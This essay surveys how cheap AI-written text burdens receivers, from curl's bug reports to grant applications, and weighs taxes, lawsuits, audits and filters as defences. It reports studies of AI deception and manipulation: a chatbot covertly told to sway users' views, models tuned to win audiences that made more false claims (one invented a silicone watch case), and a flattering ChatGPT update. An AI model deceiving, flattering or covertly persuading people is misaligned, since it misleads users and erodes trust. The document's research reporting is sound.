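The curl project, whose code transfers data in roughly 30 billion installations, used to pay rewards to people who reported flaws in it. During 2025 it received a flood of AI-written reports, many describing flaws that did not exist. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, first required people to declare whether they had used AI. According to LWN, a news site that covers free software, people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned some senders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

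The junk reports soon disappeared, but the total number did not fall. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg describes reports arriving from March at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all written with AI and most of them good. About 15 percent identified a real security flaw, as in 2024. Ending the rewards probably deterred some opportunists, but it may explain only part of the improvement because AI tools were getting better at the same time.

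Good reports took more work than bad ones because, for each real flaw, the maintainers had to write a fix, work out when it entered the code and publish a warning. By May they were getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg asked companies that rely on curl to buy support contracts, though he did not expect much to change. These contracts already paid for some maintainers to work on curl full time.

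In July the project closed its reporting channel for the month to everyone except customers with those contracts, as Stenberg had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Companies worried about the closure could have signed up. Stenberg wrote afterward in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that none did, and he concluded that commercial users were not worried. Free riding would explain the lack of sign-ups equally well, since any company could count on the existing customers to keep the maintainers employed.

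Since October 26, curl has asked people to report minor flaws in public so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg acknowledges in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws. This moves some of the cost from the maintainers to curl's users.

The reports are still worth reading. In September, Anthropic's free scanning service led to the discovery of a serious flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. But of the 45 reports Anthropic sent in November, the maintainers confirmed only five as security flaws, all minor, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Stenberg wrote that most concerned problems no user had ever run into, and that the project might reconsider taking part.

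### Stories, grant applications and cover letters

Other receivers also stopped accepting submissions or limited senders. Clarkesworld, an American science fiction magazine that pays for stories, stopped taking submissions for several weeks in February 2023, after about 500 AI-written stories arrived that month alongside 700 genuine ones. Its editor, Neil Clarke, opposed charging a submission fee because it would shut out too many honest writers. Anderson and de Palma had warned of the same effect in junk mail, where a higher charge may deter a choir before it deters a fraudster.

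The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, has limited each lead scientist to six grant applications a year since September 2025. One scientist had submitted more than 40 in a single round, and the agency suspected that AI was making this easier. IJCAI, a large AI conference, set a fee of $100 per paper for its 2026 meeting, which it said would support reviewers. Papers were exempt if none of their authors had another paper there. These rules are easier to enforce than a charge on email because each organization controls the only way to submit.

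Employers have lost information as well as time. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied cover letters on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. Before AI, a letter that addressed the employer's needs suggested that the applicant was keen and capable, because it took effort to write. They estimated in 2025 that if letters no longer carried this signal, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Good applicants therefore bear some of the cost, even if they never send a careless letter.

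### AI against debaters and canvassers

AI can also change people's minds with cheap text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people in four experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader, and rated their agreement again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with AI about something unrelated to politics.

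The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and earned bonuses for success. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the comparison chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, although the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations.

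Much of AI's advantage came from volume. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Held to the debaters' length and speed, AI only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no bearing on whether listeners felt lied to. AI wins much as it swamped curl, by producing more than the other person can check.

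In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity, and the researchers paid them £140 an hour. At that rate, a ten-minute conversation costs about £23, enough for about 230 AI conversations if each costs 10 pence.

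These effects faded considerably. In a follow-up survey 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, there was no sign of a lasting effect on donations. Someone who wanted to win a vote this way would have to reach people shortly before it, and most voters, unlike the study participants, would not be paid to listen.

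### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effects of a chatbot that people use for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with the usual features and paid registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks they divided 3,160 people into three groups.

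The researchers secretly instructed the first group's chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The second and third groups used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks. Each member of the third group then had one conversation in which AI openly argued against their view.

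Covert persuasion moved support for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance, although a broader measure based on three questions did show a small effect.

The covert chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Forty percent of its users never encountered the argument. When the subject came up, the chatbot typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings encountered the argument more than twice as often as the bottom third, but were no more persuaded by it.

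Users in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Both differences were less than a sixth of a point on a five-point scale, so many people probably noticed nothing. But the differences suggest that a company would lose some customers by doing this, and more if it did it more aggressively.

The experiment weakens the claim that hidden manipulation is the main danger, because the attempt users could plainly see had a far larger effect than the one designed to escape their notice. But Ginis and Klein's detection gap remains. A person may know that AI is trying to persuade her and still be unable to tell which of its claims are false. Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 checkable claims in the average AI conversation.

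The gap between 1 point and 21 points probably overstates the difference between the two methods. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but users in the covert group might have seen the argument weeks before they were measured, and persuasion fades. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last day, the covert effect was about three times as large as in the whole group, but still less than a third of the open effect.

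Velez and colleagues also gave the chatbot mild instructions, did not train it to be more persuasive, and studied people who knew they were in an experiment. A company could slant answers on many subjects at once, which might have a larger effect but would give outside auditors more to find. Even a 1-point shift could decide a close election. The study did not test a chatbot's flattery or a feed's choice of posts, neither of which depends on a user mentioning a particular policy.

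The charitable funder Coefficient Giving paid for this experiment, and several members of Hackenburg's team work for the British government's AI Security Institute. Donors and taxpayers have therefore covered some of the cost of finding out how much influence AI has. The findings are a public good, so companies that run chatbots can use them without having paid for them.

### Models tuned to win an audience

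The chatbots in these experiments were instructed to persuade, whereas in El and Zou (2025)'s *Moloch's Bargain* the pressure to persuade came from training. El and Zou had small AI models write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each subject, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by another AI model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the writer on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the reasons the simulated people gave.

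They used another AI model to check the messages for deception before and after training. The table gives results for the second method, and each model's gain and change in deception come from the same training run.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
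| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models became more deceptive in most cases, even though El and Zou had told them to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as made of soft silicone, which the product description did not mention. But the increases started from low levels. A company that sent 1,000 sales pitches from the trained Llama model would send about three more misleading ones than before training. Deception also fell in one case, so tuning a model to please an audience does not always make it less honest.

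El and Zou's summary makes the tradeoff between sales and deception sound worse by pairing a 6.3 percent rise in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing from a different training run. In the run with the 6.3-point sales gain, deception rose by 5.7 percent.

Simulated customers may not behave like real ones, but the researchers did one check with people. In 925 comparisons, participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch to the untrained model's 56.2 percent of the time, almost exactly the simulated result. Companies would have a reason to tune their models this way, since a seller that refused would win only about 44 of every 100 contests against a rival that did. The rival keeps the extra sales, and its customers bear the cost of the extra false claims unless a court or regulator makes the rival pay.

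### Advertising inside AI assistants

Companies that run AI assistants have begun selling advertisers access to their users. Google shows ads with some of its AI-written search answers. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and ads they see. In February 2026, OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT with Americans on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said the ads would be separate from the answers and would not influence them, and that it did not optimize ChatGPT for time spent.

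Anthropic promised the same month to keep its assistant, Claude, free of advertising. It argued that advertising would give a company an incentive to increase engagement even if it did not affect the answers. Anthropic sells subscriptions, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the arithmetic supports it. Suppose each answer costs a company 1 cent to produce. If a subscriber pays a flat $20 a month, 100 extra answers cost the company $1. If a free user brings in 2 cents of advertising with each answer, 100 extra answers earn it a net $1. The company selling subscriptions therefore gains when a user gets what she needs quickly, as long as she keeps subscribing, while the company selling advertising gains when she keeps chatting.

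The covert chatbot was held back because openings were rare, but that would be much less of an obstacle in shopping. A person who asks which mattress to buy has raised the subject herself and wants to be persuaded of something. If an assistant favored a paying brand in its answer, she could not easily tell. OpenAI has promised not to do this, and breaking the promise could lose the company the trust that makes its recommendations valuable to advertisers. But the promise is voluntary, as Meta's payments to American fact-checkers were.

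### Who pays for reporting when AI answers the question

Advertising also paid for much of the news that assistants now summarize, because newspapers' reporting attracted readers whom advertisers wanted to reach. When an assistant answers a question directly, the reader has less reason to visit the newspaper.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, model the consequences. Joseph Stiglitz won the Nobel prize in economics partly for work on markets where some people know more than others. In the model, *λ* is the share of people's time with information that goes to intermediaries such as AI assistants, which leaves *1 − λ* for the producers' own sites. In the simple version that the two economists use for their diagrams, with no false news, the amount of new reporting is

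*I = (1 − λ) × v/c*

where *v* is the value of new information to readers and *c* is the cost of producing it. Both depend on how much people already know, and a fixed share of that knowledge goes out of date in each period.

If *λ*, the share of people's time that goes to intermediaries, rises from 0.2 to 0.4, direct visits fall from 80 to 60 percent of that time, and reporting at first drops by a quarter. As the stock of knowledge shrinks, new reporting becomes more valuable relative to its cost, so some of it returns. With Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's numbers, the stock settles about 19 percent below its old level. But if intermediaries take more than about half of people's time, the remaining revenue cannot fund enough reporting to replace what goes out of date, and the stock shrinks to nothing, which they call an "information collapse". They chose the numbers to draw a diagram, so the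 halfway point is not a forecast.

The full model adds producers who may publish falsehoods because these cost less to produce than the truth. With the same settings and half of readers able to spot a lie, everything producers publish is true if a lie costs half as much to produce as the truth. If AI cuts the cost of a lie to 40 percent of the cost of the truth, 56 percent of what they publish is false.

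AI also makes information easier to find and use, so people might end up better informed even with less reporting. The model omits subscriptions and producers' reputations, which reward accuracy and would probably weaken the result. It is more persuasive about the AI companies' incentives. A single dominant company would have a reason to leave newspapers enough income to survive, because it needs their reporting. Competing companies may not, since each can take the news and rely on the others to keep newspapers in business. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Stiglitz linked the problem to AI companies that take reporting without having to pay for it.

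### Agents that do not look at advertisements

An AI agent can also visit websites for its user and report back. This protects the user's attention much as an ad blocker does, and it similarly reduces publishers' ad revenue. Hasan (2025), in *AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem in Two-Sided Ad Markets*, assumes that advertisers know what share of visits come from agents but cannot tell which ones. If a view by a person is worth *v* and agents account for a share *a* of all views, advertisers will pay only *v(1 − a)* per view.

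If a human view is worth 2 cents and agents make up 30 percent of visits, the price per view drops to 1.4 cents. Advertisers then overpay for agents' views and underpay for people's. Hasan calls this an "attention lemons" problem, after the economist George Akerlof's account of used cars, in which buyers who cannot tell a bad car from a good one pay a middling price for both.

A person who sends an AI agent to a website considers only her own convenience. Suppose the visit leaves her half a cent better off and the publisher loses 2 cents. Unless the AI company earns at least 1.5 cents from the visit, the three are worse off overall. Hasan proposes a fee on each delegated visit to correct this, and finds that a publisher does better by charging agents for entry than by blocking them or doing nothing. He also describes a tipping point beyond which advertising can no longer support the sites.

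In the example, advertisers' inability to tell agents from people does not change publishers' total revenue. Publishers receive 1.4 cents for each of 100 views, or $1.40. If advertisers could identify the 70 human views, they would pay 2 cents for each, which also comes to $1.40. Better detection would move money toward sites with more human readers, but it would not replace the readers who have left. Personal AI filters that strip advertisements from pages would also reduce the number of people who see them, and publishers might respond by showing more advertisements to those who still read the pages themselves.

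Receivers have borne much of the new burden in working time, because they have to check the useless messages to find the useful ones. Some have shifted part of that burden to senders through fees and limits. Curl's paying customers, research funders and taxpayers paid for some of the rest because they needed the software or wanted to know how persuasive AI had become. People still have little defense against fluent arguments they have no time to check, and publishers have little against software that uses their work without bringing them readers.

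## Proposals for funding cognitive defense, 2024 to 2026

Economists, computer scientists and state officials have proposed several ways to pay for defending attention, so that people do not have to check everything themselves. Some would charge the companies that capture attention, while others would rely on taxpayers, AI developers, a coalition of organizations, or users who buy filters. So far, lawsuits have taken far more money from platforms than any tax has.

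### A tax on capturing attention

Platforms pay for the engineers and servers that keep people scrolling, but not for what the scrolling costs users or anyone else. *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (Belgroun, Michel and Gandon, 2025) proposes a Pigouvian tax to charge platforms for those costs. In theory, the tax on each unit of attention should equal the difference between what the last unit costs society and what it costs the platform, at the level of use that would be best for society.

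Nobody can calculate that difference yet. Belgroun and colleagues therefore start from a simpler formula, which Carnovale and Ramirez proposed in 2022, and add a charge for notifications:

*T = the sum, over all users, of f(x − X) + g(n − N)*

*x* is the time a user spends on the platform, *n* is the number of notifications it sends her, and *X* and *N* are the thresholds above which the tax applies. Each part of the tax is zero up to its threshold and increases with the excess above it. Carnovale and Ramirez set the charge for time in proportion to the extra revenue the platform earns when the average user spends slightly more time on it.

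Suppose the limits are one hour and ten notifications a day, and the platform earns $1 from each extra hour. The tax takes $1 for each hour over the limit and 1 cent for each extra notification. For a user who gets 25 notifications and stays for 90 minutes, the platform owes 50 cents for the extra half hour and 15 cents for the extra notifications. It owes nothing for a user who gets eight notifications and stays for 45 minutes.

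Suppose that without those 15 extra notifications, the first user would have left after 70 minutes. Before the tax, the notifications earned the platform 33 cents. With the tax, the platform hands over that 33 cents and pays another 15 cents, so it does better not to send them.

Belgroun and colleagues know of no country with such a tax. Uganda taxed social media in 2018, but it charged users and aimed more to silence critics than to protect anyone. The closest precedent they offer is a tax that airlines pay at some French airports to fund measures against noise.

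Noise is much easier to measure than the harm from time online. An hour of a good course on YouTube and an hour of short videos count the same under the formula, although they probably do different amounts of harm. An exact tax would also have to subtract the benefits of being online. Some of the harm falls on the user, and a tax on harm to others would not normally count it unless she has a self-control problem.

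Belgroun and colleagues reply that many countries tax carbon emissions even though economists still dispute how much damage the emissions do. The comparison only partly helps, because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. Carnovale and Ramirez avoid having to price the harm by basing the charge on the platform's revenue, which removes the reward for keeping people longer. But the charge discourages useful extra time on the platform as much as wasted time.

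Companies could also avoid the thresholds by splitting one app into several, since someone who spends 50 minutes a day on each of three apps would trigger no tax. Belgroun and colleagues point out that splitting could still help a little, because switching apps gives people a natural point to stop. Taxing only the largest platforms would spare small companies the expense, but it would also exempt small apps with very aggressive designs.

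It is also uncertain who would bear the tax. Suppose a thousand ad views cost $10, and the tax is $2 per thousand. If the price rises to $11, the advertisers and the platform each bear $1. If advertisers have no alternative to the platform, the price may rise by nearly the full $2, and the platform will have little reason to capture less attention. The tax works best if advertisers can easily spend their money elsewhere, because the platform then has to bear most of the tax or sell fewer ads.

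### Taxes on digital advertising

A tax on advertising revenue does not require measuring anyone's screen time. Acemoglu and Johnson, in *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* (2024), propose a 50 percent tax on a company's American digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. They chose revenue because companies can move profits to low-tax countries. They would leave subscription income untaxed because they want companies to change their business model.

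In 2021, the economist Paul Romer proposed a tax similar to Acemoglu and Johnson's to encourage the largest companies to break up, with no charge below $5 billion and rates that rise with revenue. A company with $2.5 billion in digital advertising revenue would owe $1 billion under Acemoglu and Johnson's plan and nothing under Romer's. Acemoglu and Johnson think a breakup would achieve little if each new company still depended on advertising.

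Their tax could well make subscriptions more profitable than advertising for a platform. At a rate of 50 percent, Facebook would keep about $8 of the $16.10 a month it earned from the average American or Canadian user in 2022. Subscriptions would then earn more if they brought in over $8 a month per current user, counting those who left rather than pay. People want far more than $8 to give up Facebook for a month, but they would usually pay much less to keep it than they would want for giving it up.

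The tax would apply equally to a roofer's honest search ad and to an ad that a model targets at someone easy to persuade. Acemoglu and Johnson answer that much advertising is an arms race in which companies spend to cancel out their rivals' messages, so society would lose little from having less of it. This argument is reasonable for two soda brands, but less so for a new business that nobody has heard of.

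Subscriptions also have problems. A chatbot that flatters people may keep its subscribers, and in Liu and colleagues' model of content moderation, a subscription platform sometimes does best by removing no content.

The tax Maryland passed in 2021, the country's first on digital advertising, was much smaller. ABC News' *Maryland tax court voids digital ad tax* (2026) reports that the rate started at 2.5 percent for companies with more than $100 million in worldwide revenue and reached 10 percent at $15 billion. The state expected to raise about $250 million a year for schools.

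Opponents said businesses would end up paying the tax. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, estimated that cheap digital advertising saved Maryland's businesses and consumers between $1.2 billion and $2 billion a year. Even if platforms had passed on the whole $250 million, the tax would have offset only 13 to 21 percent of that saving. Maryland had tried to stop companies from telling customers about the tax, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that this violated the companies' right to free speech.

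In August 2026 the Maryland Tax Court struck down the digital advertising tax itself and ordered refunds to Apple, Google and Peacock TV. It ruled that the tax violated several parts of the Constitution, partly because the rates depended on worldwide revenue. It also ruled that the tax violated the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a federal law that bars states from taxing online commerce if they do not tax similar services offline. The court saw little difference between digital advertisements and print or billboard ones, which Maryland did not tax. State legislative leaders expect the case to continue.

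A state could meet the last objection by taxing all advertising. Nearly every state has long exempted advertising from sales tax, according to ITEP, a tax think tank. Its *Taxing Advertising Would Modernize State Sales Tax Bases for the Information Age* puts traditional media at roughly a quarter of American advertising spending, so most of the revenue would still come from digital advertising. But the tax would also reach local newspapers and radio stations, which do little AI optimization and have already lost much of their income. Washington State exempted newspapers and broadcasters when it extended its sales tax to many advertising services in October 2025. That exemption may expose the state to the objection that defeated Maryland.

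Congress could avoid much of this by passing a national tax, since it has power over interstate commerce and can amend its own Internet Tax Freedom Act. The tax would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, and the companies that owe the most would have a concentrated interest in stopping it.

### Lawsuits over addictive design

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, whom the court called Kaley. By her account, she got hooked on social media in childhood, and her mental health suffered as a result. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July.

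Section 230 largely rules out suing platforms over users' posts, so Kaley's lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay. *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), a post on the technology policy blog Techdirt, objects that the lawyers relabeled editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects. On that view, the verdicts remove most of Section 230's protection without Congress repealing it. The post also disputes the science of social media addiction.

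The objection is also constitutional. In 2024 the Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a platform expresses itself when it applies its own standards to decide which posts to show, much as a newspaper does when it chooses stories. If so, a jury that punishes a platform for its feed may be punishing speech. A small forum that cannot afford a five-week trial might stop hosting lawful discussions to avoid being sued.

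Some features work the same way whatever the posts are about, and a rule against notifications at 2 a.m. does not favor one opinion over another. The Supreme Court also said that it was not dealing with feeds that respond solely to how users behave, which describes some engagement ranking fairly well. But autoplay would hold nobody if every video were dull, so it is hard to separate a feature's harm entirely from the content. Lawsuits over notifications and missing time limits are therefore stronger than lawsuits over ranking, which probably matters more to what people end up reading.

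Kaley's case was a test for thousands of similar ones. If 3,000 plaintiffs each won $6 million, the companies would owe $18 billion. Most of the companies have preferred to settle. CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026) reports that Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled after Alphabet, Meta and TikTok did. Snap's deals ended the second Los Angeles test trial during jury selection, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. The settlements compensate those plaintiffs but leave the legal questions open, at least until the appeals court rules on Kaley's case.

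Public bodies have sued over their own costs, as the states did with tobacco. A Kentucky school district sued Meta for what it had spent on students' mental health, and Meta settled in May, a month before the trial (Ortutay, 2026, *A school district’s lawsuit against Meta for mental health costs*). The largest settlement came in August, a week into a trial in Oakland. It covers claims by 47 states, which accused Meta of deliberately designing its platforms to addict children and of hiding this from the public (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

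The California Attorney General's office says Meta's settlement payments could reach $17 billion over ten years, subject to court approval. That is about $1.7 billion a year, or roughly three days of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. A separate agreement with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

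The terms may matter more than the money. Meta agreed to set daily time limits for minors by default, block their overnight use unless a parent lifts the block, and send them no push notifications during school hours. It also agreed to check users' ages more strictly and to limit features, such as "like" counts, that encourage teenagers to compare themselves with others. An independent auditor will assess whether Meta complies.

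A teenager who runs out of time on Instagram can open TikTok instead, so an unusual clause in the settlement ties part of Meta's payment to its competitors. Meta will pay about $5 billion of the total only if YouTube and TikTok each adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night mode and age checks, and each pay a matching amount, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Half of that money depends on each company. If the states won these terms from YouTube, they would collect about $5 billion from YouTube and another $2.5 billion from Meta. This gives them a strong reason to pursue both companies, and Meta gains if its competitors have to follow the same rules.

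The students who wanted everyone to leave TikTok at once had a similar problem, since each of them lost by leaving alone. The settlement would come closer than any personal time limit to moving a whole group together, but only for minors. It gives adults no time limit and no money, and Meta could recover some of its costs by showing them more advertisements.

### Public testing and outside auditors

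Taxes and lawsuits both depend on evidence of what a system does to people. The British government created what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and taxpayers pay for its tests of AI models, including tests of how well they persuade. The institute's researchers worked with several universities on *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 percent, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring arguments to each person mattered less. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

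Persuasiveness depends heavily on choices that a developer can change after an evaluator has finished, so testing has to be repeated. One round is fairly cheap. A test with 5,000 people at £3 each would cost £15,000 per model. Finding out whether months of use change someone's beliefs or habits costs far more. Following the same 5,000 people for a year at £10 each per month would cost £600,000, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model.

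Some AI safety researchers have called for independent evaluators who would use simulated people to detect AI's short-term effects quickly and recruit real people to study long-term ones. Critics reply that an accurate simulation of how people respond to AI would also help a company learn to manipulate them. This is a real danger, but simulations would help outside evaluators more, because a company with millions of users can already experiment on them directly. Long-term studies are also difficult because few people would knowingly agree to talk to a chatbot that might make them delusional, and it is getting harder to find a comparison group that does not use AI.

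Britain's institute cannot stop a company from releasing a model, and it depends on companies for early access. Because it publishes its results, other governments can wait for Britain to pay for the research. Public money may be easiest to obtain for work that protects children, because voters of all parties worry about them.

In the United States, the developers are due to pay for outside checks. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. They made the commitment under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement they signed with President Trump in September.

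These audits may not cover manipulation. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, and an auditor who checks whether a company follows its controls will look for flattery or hidden persuasion only if the controls mention them. The auditor of Meta's settlement with the states has a clearer task, because the settlement lists what Meta must do.

Companies that choose and pay their own auditors may also prefer lenient ones. Corporate accounting has the same weakness, but investors still find audited accounts more useful than unaudited ones, partly because auditors who miss a fraud can lose their licenses or be sued. Auditors who miss manipulation face little risk of either, since the people manipulated may never notice.

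### A shared registry of manipulation techniques

Ginis and Klein want a version of Project Glasswing for human minds. It could begin with a shared registry of known manipulation techniques, like the databases of software flaws. Before a company released an AI model widely, evaluators would measure how much it flatters people, how persuasive it is and how it influences their behavior. Systems that write for large audiences would have to be more transparent, especially if they personalize what they write. Ginis and Klein point out that similar safeguards already exist for financial services, medical claims and advertising aimed at children.

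The case for testing before release is fairly strong. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after users complained that it flattered them excessively, and the company acknowledged that its release tests had not looked specifically for this. Users noticed because the flattery was obvious, and they would be less likely to complain about a milder version.

Part of the registry already exists. DISARM is an open catalog of disinformation techniques, modeled on one for cyberattacks, and the European Union's diplomatic service uses it to describe foreign influence campaigns. It deals with deliberate campaigns, so it does not cover chatbots that flatter users or feeds that promote provocative posts as a result of their training.

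Those cases are harder to list because an entry would have to describe the circumstances as well as the technique. A doctor who frightens a smoker into quitting uses the same technique as a fraudster who frightens a pensioner into moving her savings. A public list might also teach manipulators. Software companies usually fix a flaw before anyone publishes the details, but nobody can remove people's susceptibility to fear. Still, advertisers and fraudsters already learn what works by testing it on millions of people, so the list would probably teach them less than it would teach regulators, teachers and people who build filters.

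Teachers could use "prebunking", which means showing people a weak example of a manipulation technique before they meet the real thing. *The Measurement Crisis in Cognitive Warfare Defence* (Vasilescu, 2026) compared four kinds of defense and found that prebunking had the best evidence. In large field studies, it improved people's ability to detect manipulation by 55 to 60 percent. However, more than 89 percent of the studies reviewed measured people's abilities rather than their behavior, and someone who can spot a false choice in a quiz may still share a post that contains one.

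Ginis and Klein cite the $100 million behind Glasswing but do not say who would pay for their version. Glasswing's partners had systems of their own to protect. AI companies might contribute to a registry to protect their reputations or discourage stricter laws. A social media company would gladly help list the tricks of fraudsters who impersonate it, but it would have little interest in adding an entry on infinite scrolling.

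British banks have a better reason to pay, because they have to refund many scam victims. Suppose a registry costs £3 million a year and refunds cost the banks £300 million. The registry would pay for itself if it prevented one scam in a hundred. The banks would want it to concentrate on scams, so governments could pay for its other work out of general taxes or the fees regulators already charge large platforms.

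Court settlements are another possible source of funding. Meta's agreement with the states will create an independent foundation for research on social media, and Meta will give it data from users who consent. The foundation resembles the one behind the "truth" campaign, whose main funding ended after 2003. The new foundation will study teenagers' well-being, so it could help document how feeds affect them, but it seems much less suited to research on adults who talk to chatbots.

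With these funders, a registry would probably cover scams well and teenagers' feeds fairly well, but it would cover little of the pleasant, legal influence on adults. Volunteers and charitable donors could fill some of that gap, as they have with ad-blocking lists.

### Filters that users buy

Users could also pay for AI that filters their feeds. The filter could remove advertisements, move hostile posts down, or warn that a message resembles a known scam. In 2025 Piccardi and colleagues tested a browser extension of this kind, which used a language model to reorder people's feeds on X without X's cooperation.

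The computing need not be expensive. A feed of 300 posts a day, averaging 100 words each, contains 900,000 words a month, which a small model could filter for 9 cents if reading a million words costs 10 cents. People would apparently pay more than that, since participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment valued three weeks of time limits at $4.20. A filter also avoids part of the trap the students described, because users can still see their friends' posts.

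It is less certain to make her happier. In one of the experiments, hiding toxic posts seemed to worsen people's anxiety and depression. Filters for AI-written or deceptive material also become less reliable as attackers adapt, and Vasilescu found that AI detection systems lost 45 to 50 percent of their accuracy between the laboratory and real use.

A free filter has the same conflict of interest as free antivirus software and ad blockers. Suppose 3 in 100 users would pay $5 a month for a filter, or $15 in total. If brands would pay 20 cents a month per user to have the filter favor their posts, a company could earn $20 a month from the same 100 users by giving the filter away. Users could not easily detect the favoritism, since they would never see the original order. The antivirus company Avast sold its users' browsing records for years, and a filter's records would reveal more, including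 what a person read and which arguments worked on her.

Open-source filters that run on the user's device would remove most of this conflict, because outsiders could inspect the code and the records would never leave the device. Volunteers would have to maintain the filters, as they do for EasyList.

Platforms can also refuse access. In 2021 Facebook banned Louis Barclay, a British developer, over a browser extension that let people unfollow all their friends and groups, emptying their feeds. Ethan Zuckerman, an American professor, wanted to build a similar tool and asked a federal court to declare it protected by Section 230, which covers software that helps people block material they find objectionable. The judge dismissed his case in 2024 as premature because he had not built the tool. A platform can keep filters out of its own phone app without threatening anyone.

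Legislators could require platforms to let users connect a filter of their choice, which would cost taxpayers very little. Platforms would object that outside software might leak friends' private posts, as apps connected to Facebook did in the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018. A filter that runs entirely on the user's device would address much of that concern.

A right to use filters would still help some people more than others. Belgroun and colleagues warn that people increasingly need money to reclaim their attention. They cite research in which better-educated families tried to take control of their internet use while others experienced its harms more passively. People who most need a filter may be the least likely to look for one, and those who cannot pay would have to choose between the platform's own feed and a free filter that also has to satisfy other customers.
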